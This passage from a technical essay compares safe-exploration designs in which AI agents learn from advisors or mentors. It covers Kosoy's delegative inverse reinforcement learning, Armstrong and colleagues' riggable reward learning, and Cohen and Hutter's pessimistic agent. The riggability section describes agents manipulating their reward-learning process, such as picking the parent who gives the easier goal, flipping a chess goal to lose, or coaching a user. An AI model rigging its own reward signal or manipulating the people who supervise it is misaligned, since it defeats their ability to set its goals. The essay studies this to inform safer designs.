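probability of that action ≤ e^(−βΔ) × probability of the advisor's most likely action.

The number β measures how rational the advisor is. Each round counts e^(−1/t) times as much as the one before, so t is the horizon. Wasting one round of full reward lowers the normalized total reward by about 1/t, and a trap that ends all reward lowers it by about 1.

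By Kosoy's theorem, if β grows faster than t^(2/3), the agent's regret, now measured by W, goes to zero under every hypothesis on the list. Any Bayes-optimal agent that gives every hypothesis nonzero prior probability achieves this.

In the comments, Kosoy illustrates the condition with three actions. The first is a trap that gives a reward of 0 forever, the second wastes a round, and the third earns 1. When t = 1,000, t^(2/3) is 100. An advisor with β = 100 takes the good action about 52% of the time and wastes the round about 48% of the time, but takes the trap with a probability below 10⁻⁴³. When t = 1,000,000 and β = 10,000, the advisor takes the good action 50.2% of the time and wastes the round 49.8% of the time. The advisor can be almost indifferent to wasting a round but must be extremely averse to traps.

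A fixed β isn't enough, because an advisor with β = 10 has about a 2% chance of taking the trap within t rounds when t = 1,000, but about a 20% chance when t = 10,000. One commenter asked how the agent could avoid traps if a softmax advisor takes every action with positive probability. Kosoy answered that the advisor's policy depends on t, and that the probability of a trap goes to zero as t grows. This condition is weaker than sanity, which requires a probability of exactly zero, but the advisor has to become more careful whenever the designers extend the horizon.

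The condition is easy to meet when nothing is irreversible. For example, if the reward depends only on the latest action and observation, an advisor might choose actions by applying softmax to the next reward, with the same degree of randomness at every horizon. The advisor's β is then proportional to t, which makes the advisor more rational than the theorem requires.

### Why the exponent is two thirds

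The agent in Kosoy's proof delegates whenever every action has an expected loss above β⁻¹t^(−1/3). When it acts alone, it loses at most this much per round, or about t^(2/3)/β over t rounds.

Delegating also loses reward, about 1/β each time, because the advisor chooses imperfectly. If the agent is unsure enough to delegate, its hypotheses disagree about the advisor's behaviour by roughly t^(−1/3). The information in one observation is roughly the square of this difference, so the agent needs on the order of t^(2/3) delegations, which lose about t^(2/3)/β in total. At this threshold, that equals the loss from acting alone. A lower threshold would mean more delegations, and a higher one would mean larger losses when the agent acts alone. Both losses vanish only if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

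In the three-action example, suppose t = 1,000 and β = 1,000, so the advisor takes the good action 73% of the time and wastes the round otherwise. The agent doesn't know which action is which, so it starts with six hypotheses. A wasted round loses 1/1,000 and the threshold is 1/10,000, so the agent keeps delegating until it is at least 90% sure which action is good. It reaches that point when the advisor has chosen one action three more times than any other, which takes about six delegations on average.

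The agent then repeats that action forever. The chance that it picked the action that wastes rounds is about 5%, so it earns 0.95 on average, compared with the advisor's 0.73. If t and β are both a million, the agent waits for a lead of five, which takes about 11 delegations and lowers the chance of a wrong pick to 0.7%.

As with the 2019 theorem, the proven bound is much weaker than the example. *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* gives an explicit version of the bound, averaged over the hypotheses. For six hypotheses, three actions and β = t, this bound falls below 0.1 only when the horizon exceeds about 48 billion rounds.

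### The advisor's faults become the agent's goals

Inferring the reward makes the agent careful again in the town with the paperclip plant, because the advisor there satisfies the softmax condition with β of about 1.4t.

In the workshop, the advisor rests on 80% of rounds, so an agent with the same design concludes that resting is the goal and rests forever. The owner, whose objective is R, gets 0.4 a round, less than the 0.52 the advisor would have produced alone. The same happens if the advisor wants the work done but is too tired to do much of it, because the theory treats the advisor's most likely action as the best one. An agent that knew R could have corrected for the advisor's tiredness.

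The advisor who wouldn't mind losing the machine is a more serious case. A smashed machine is worth as much as a day of rest under that advisor's W, so smashing it causes no regret. This advisor isn't sane by R but can satisfy every assumption when W is the standard, and the theorem's guarantee then allows the agent to destroy the machine.

The people affected may also differ from the people who advise. Suppose the town's advisor is a mayor who looks after only their own voters, who make up 60% of residents. An agent that infers the mayor's goal perfectly will neglect the other 40% on every round.

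### An advisor with beliefs instead of knowledge

Kosoy admits it is unrealistic to assume that the advisor knows the true environment. But without any outside knowledge, the agent would face the same problem as in the original two-world example. The agent can at least do as well as its designers' knowledge allows.

Kosoy proves a version of this in Corollary 1. The advisor assigns a probability to each environment and acts almost rationally given those beliefs. The agent doesn't know these beliefs, but under its prior they are calibrated, so if it learns that the advisor considers an environment 97% likely, it will also consider that environment 97% likely. The agent's expected utility, calculated with the advisor's beliefs, then approaches the best that anyone with those beliefs could achieve.

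For example, an advisor who wants the machine to work is 97% sure that the left lever starts it and the right lever smashes it. The agent doesn't know which lever is which, so it delegates, and the advisor pulls the left lever. By the advisor's beliefs, this has a 3% chance of smashing the machine. If people who feel 97% sure are right only 80% of the time, the real risk is 20%. Under the corollary the risk is still 3%, so the advisor's overconfidence makes the agent overconfident too.

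Corollary 2 gives a stronger guarantee if the environments the advisor considers possible form a learnable class, meaning that some policy could learn to do well in each of them. The agent then does nearly as well as if it had known the true environment. An advisor who is wrong about which of three harmless tools works best does no lasting damage, because the agent can try all three. The agent can't correct a mistake about the levers this way, because nobody gets a second try.

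### Corruption as an avoidable event

The same post allows corrupt states if corruption is an avoidable event. This means that some policy keeps almost all of the attainable value while making corruption very unlikely for a time D(t), which grows faster than the horizon t.

One commenter objected that this is nearly trivial, since even a guaranteed brick in the face on round 2 would count as avoidable if D(t) were always 1. The commenter treated D as growing more slowly than t, but it grows faster in the published definition, so the policy must avoid the brick.

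The condition on the advisor is harder to accept. Before any corruption, the advisor must behave as if a corrupted agent would do its best to minimise W. In the personal assistant example, the user values ordinary service at 0.7 a round. If the worst possible service is worth 0, accepting the coaching course would count as a loss of 0.7. With t = 1,000 and β = 100, the user could accept the course at most e⁻⁷⁰ times as often as ordinary service, which is less than once in 10³⁰ rounds. Kosoy calls the condition much too strong in general, because the agent might already know enough to detect the corruption and continue without the advisor.

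*Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* replaced this condition in November 2017. The new condition uses the loss the advisor seems to attach to each action, inferred from how often they take it. An action taken e^(−βL) times as often as the advisor's favourite has an apparent loss of L, and an action they never take has an infinite apparent loss. Over any course of events, the discounted sum of the apparent losses must be at least as large as that of the real losses, apart from an error that vanishes as the horizon grows.

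The advisor can behave arbitrarily in a corrupt state if reaching that state requires an action they would never choose. This condition resembles local sanity, except that the agent still has to learn the reward.

Suppose a partially corrupt advisor underrates the loss on each round by a tenth of a round's reward, which is 0.0001 when t = 1,000. These errors add up to about 0.1 over the horizon, so an uncorrupted advisor has to overrate the loss from becoming corrupt by at least 0.1. With β = 1,000, this excess alone makes the corrupting action e⁻¹⁰⁰ times as likely. The condition is more flexible than the original, but it still requires an uncorrupted advisor to be almost perfectly reluctant to take the corrupting action.

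### When the agent can choose what it learns

In Kosoy's design, the reward is a fact about the world that the agent tries to discover. Each hypothesis fixes the reward in advance, so corrupting the advisor doesn't change what the agent should maximise. Some systems instead define the goal as the answer they receive from the advisor, which gives them a reason to influence that answer.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, use the example of a child who asks a parent which career to aim for. The first answer settles the matter. If the answer is "banker", the child can easily earn a reward of 10, and if it is "doctor", only 1. Whether the child can manipulate the process depends on what the parents would say:

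- If both parents would give the same answer, there is a fact to discover, and it makes no difference whom the child asks. The process is *uninfluenceable*, because the right reward function depends only on the environment.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child expects an even mixture of the two careers whoever they ask. The process is *unriggable*, because no policy changes the expected reward function. But when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent still determines the career.
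- If the mother would certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing a parent. The process is *riggable*.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Conversely, Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process has the same expected reward function as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible environments is large enough.

An unriggable process can still lead to very bad results. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse its goal from winning to losing, which doesn't affect which side it will play. Either way, it has an equal chance of wanting white or black to win, so the expected reward function stays the same. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its goal.

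With a riggable process, the agent may choose an action that lowers its reward under every reward function it could learn. Suppose asking the mother loses the child one unit of reward whatever the career, so asking the father would be better for both a future banker and a future doctor. The child still asks the mother, because a banker's reward of 10, minus 1, is more than a doctor's reward of 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads to such a sacrifice, and that every riggable one would after a suitable relabelling of its reward functions.

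Their remedy is to use a counterfactual standard, the answer the agent would have received if it had followed some default policy. They tested it in a small gridworld with the mother, the father, a pile of money and a stethoscope. The default policy was to walk straight to the mother, so her answer counted as correct. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The table gives the true reward of the best policy for each learner.

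| What the parents would say | Ordinary learner | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same answer, either one equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, both learners already know what the mother would say, but the ordinary one must walk over and hear it before the answer counts. In the second, the ordinary learner avoids asking because it can count the money at half its value until it asks. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer.

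The personal assistant has the same incentive if its designers define W as whatever the user wants in the end, because it can then change W by coaching the user. If they define W as what the user would have wanted without the assistant, coaching doesn't change it. The counterfactual definition doesn't make the standard a good one, though, since a system that follows a mother's wishes will still do so if she wants a banker in the family for the money. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it is almost certainly riggable. Designers would therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent".

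Kosoy's later proposal PreDCA, short for precursor detection, classification and assistance, tries to infer the user's utility function without waiting for an advisor's demonstrations. For each hypothesis about the universe, the agent works out which programs are running, tries to identify the user among them and infers the user's utility function. A function fits well if few other policies would score as highly on it as the user's actual policy. But a function that rewards acting exactly like the user fits perfectly and reveals nothing about what the user wants. *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) builds on PreDCA and proposes to find human values inside an AI system's model of the world, then use inverse reinforcement learning to direct the system's choice of policy. Even if these methods worked, the agent would still adopt the goals of whichever person it identified as the user.

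### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Other designs keep a reward function and lower the standard of success. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that sees its rewards and can hand any round to a mentor. It has a countable list of world-models and another of mentor-models, and each list must contain the truth. The world may depend on the whole history, and every reward the agent actually receives must exceed some positive minimum. The mentor doesn't have to be sane or nearly rational. On each round, the agent does the following:

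1. It takes its most probable world-models until together they cover a fixed share of its belief, such as 95%.
2. It finds the policy whose lowest expected reward among these models is highest.
3. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random according to its beliefs, and calculates what the mentor would earn under them.
4. It hands over the round if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

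Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually reaches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of the agent handing a round over to the mentor goes to zero. They give no rate for either result, and note that traps make regret bounds impossible in environments this general.

The performance result compares the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current position. Plaut and colleagues classify it with the standards that don't count earlier errors, so an agent that had wrecked the machine could still meet the standard.

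A separate theorem provides protection against such errors. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause any sufficiently simple event that has never happened before, though the mentor still might. The proof adds a world-model that matches the real world until the event and gives zero reward from then on. Until the event happens, the evidence can't favor the true model over this one. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps this model under consideration and either avoids the event or lets the mentor act.

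If the agent is 100b% pessimistic and the added model has prior probability w, the chance that the agent causes the event first is at most (1−b)/w. When w is one in a million, the agent has to be 99.999999% pessimistic to bring this bound down to 1%. Designers could raise w by first letting the mentor act alone for a long time.

This protects the town even if conversion doubles the reward, though the rewards would have to be shifted so that none is zero. Nobody has converted the town before, so a pessimistic enough agent won't do it unless the mentor does. Kosoy's agent, with only sane advisors on its list, would convert the town on the first round.

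The theorem also handles the ten-part device better than Kosoy's check does. Although each step of building the device has a precedent, completing it doesn't, so the agent would stop before adding the tenth part, even if the mentor might have added it. But good events can be unprecedented too. The same caution would discourage the agent from performing the first operation of a new kind, however many lives it might save.

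Once the mentor has done something dangerous, the theorem no longer gives any assurance that the agent will avoid it, and the agent may even do it more often than the mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between actions with rewards of 1 and 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, in the long run it takes the better action more than half the time. That is an improvement here, but if a mentor occasionally ran the machine fast, the theorem alone wouldn't rule out the agent doing so more often.

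### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues begin with an agent whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe. On each of T rounds, the action taken has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the overall chance of survival. The mentor follows a fixed rule that assigns one action to each situation. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. The agent never observes the probabilities and sees the mentor's action only when it asks.

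Their main assumption is local generalisation. If two situations are a distance d apart, using the mentor's action from one in the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L·d, for some constant L. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should also suit a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the distance between those two spots has to be defined as large.

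Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's rule can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks for help on a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero will in some cases almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. They therefore assume that the rule belongs to a known class simple enough to learn. One version limits the class's Littlestone dimension, the number of wrong predictions an opponent can force on the best learner. Another limits the class's VC dimension, a different measure of complexity, and requires that the situations not be too concentrated.

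The agent in the later paper by Plaut and colleagues learns the mentor's rule from occasional random questions and uses it to predict what the mentor would do. Before taking the predicted action, it finds the nearest earlier situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action. If that situation is more than ε away, the agent asks again. A wrong prediction can add at most L·ε to the risk, because the mentor has taken the same action within distance ε. Both ε and the frequency of the random questions depend on T, so the total added risk and the rate of asking can both go to zero.

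The paper extends this to decision processes in which actions have lasting effects and the agent also has to earn reward. The agent starts in the same state as the mentor, and its regret is the reward the mentor would have earned minus its own, so regret includes the effects of earlier errors. Local generalisation must now hold for the probabilities of the next state. The algorithm stays the same. If the agent adds almost nothing to the chance of catastrophe, however catastrophe is defined, the states it visits must stay close to the mentor's, and so must its reward.

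If n numbers describe each state, the average regret per round over T rounds shrinks roughly like T^(−1/(2n+2)). Without constants and logarithms, this rate gives 0.1 after 10,000 rounds when n = 1 and after 10²² rounds when n = 10. Plaut and colleagues don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use. It takes a lot of computation, and it needs perfect measurements of how similar two states are.

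Their agent never uses a reward signal, so it would behave the same way under any reward. This matters when R and W differ, because the agent is guaranteed to do nearly as well as its mentor on R, on W and on the residents' welfare simultaneously.

### What matching a mentor is worth

If a mentor accepts a 0.1% risk of catastrophe on every round, their chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. An agent with no regret, as Plaut and colleagues define it, has the same chance of surviving. It meets that definition even if another action would have carried no risk.

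The standard becomes very easy to meet over longer periods. The same mentor has less than a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds. The regret is a difference between two probabilities, so even an agent that caused the catastrophe on the first round would have a regret below 0.00005. The later paper compares the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which avoids this problem. If the logarithms differ by 0.1, the agent's chance of survival is about 90% of the mentor's, however small the mentor's chance is.

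Kosoy's 2019 agent has to match the best policy for R. In the workshop with two speeds, running the machine fast carries the same 0.1% risk. Over 10,000 rounds, a mentor who always runs it fast earns about 1,000 on average, and one who always runs it slowly earns 6,000. An agent that matches the fast mentor misses 5,000 units of reward, which counts as no regret by the mentor's standard but would be a large regret by Kosoy's. Kosoy's theorem doesn't guarantee the better result either, because the fast mentor violates the first clause of sanity on every round, so the theorem doesn't apply.

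The original town, where conversion yields no more reward than clipping under R and the advisor clips on one round in five, shows how much the results depend on the standard. For the agent of Plaut and colleagues, suppose the advisor follows a fixed schedule that the state records. The table gives the average reward per round over a long horizon, assuming that each theorem's other conditions hold.

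| Agent | Standard | Average R | Average W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's agent from 2019 | Best policy by R | 1 | 0 |
| Delegative inverse reinforcement learning | Best policy by W | 0 | 1 |
| Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent | At least the mentor's R | 0.2 or more | 0.8 or less |
| The agent of Plaut and colleagues | The mentor's result by any reward | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The pessimistic agent could clip on every round and leave the residents without care, because its performance is measured only by R. The agent of Plaut and colleagues gives up the chance to improve on its mentor, and in return the residents keep nearly all the care they had before. If the mentor neglected 40% of the residents, the agent would neglect the same 40%.
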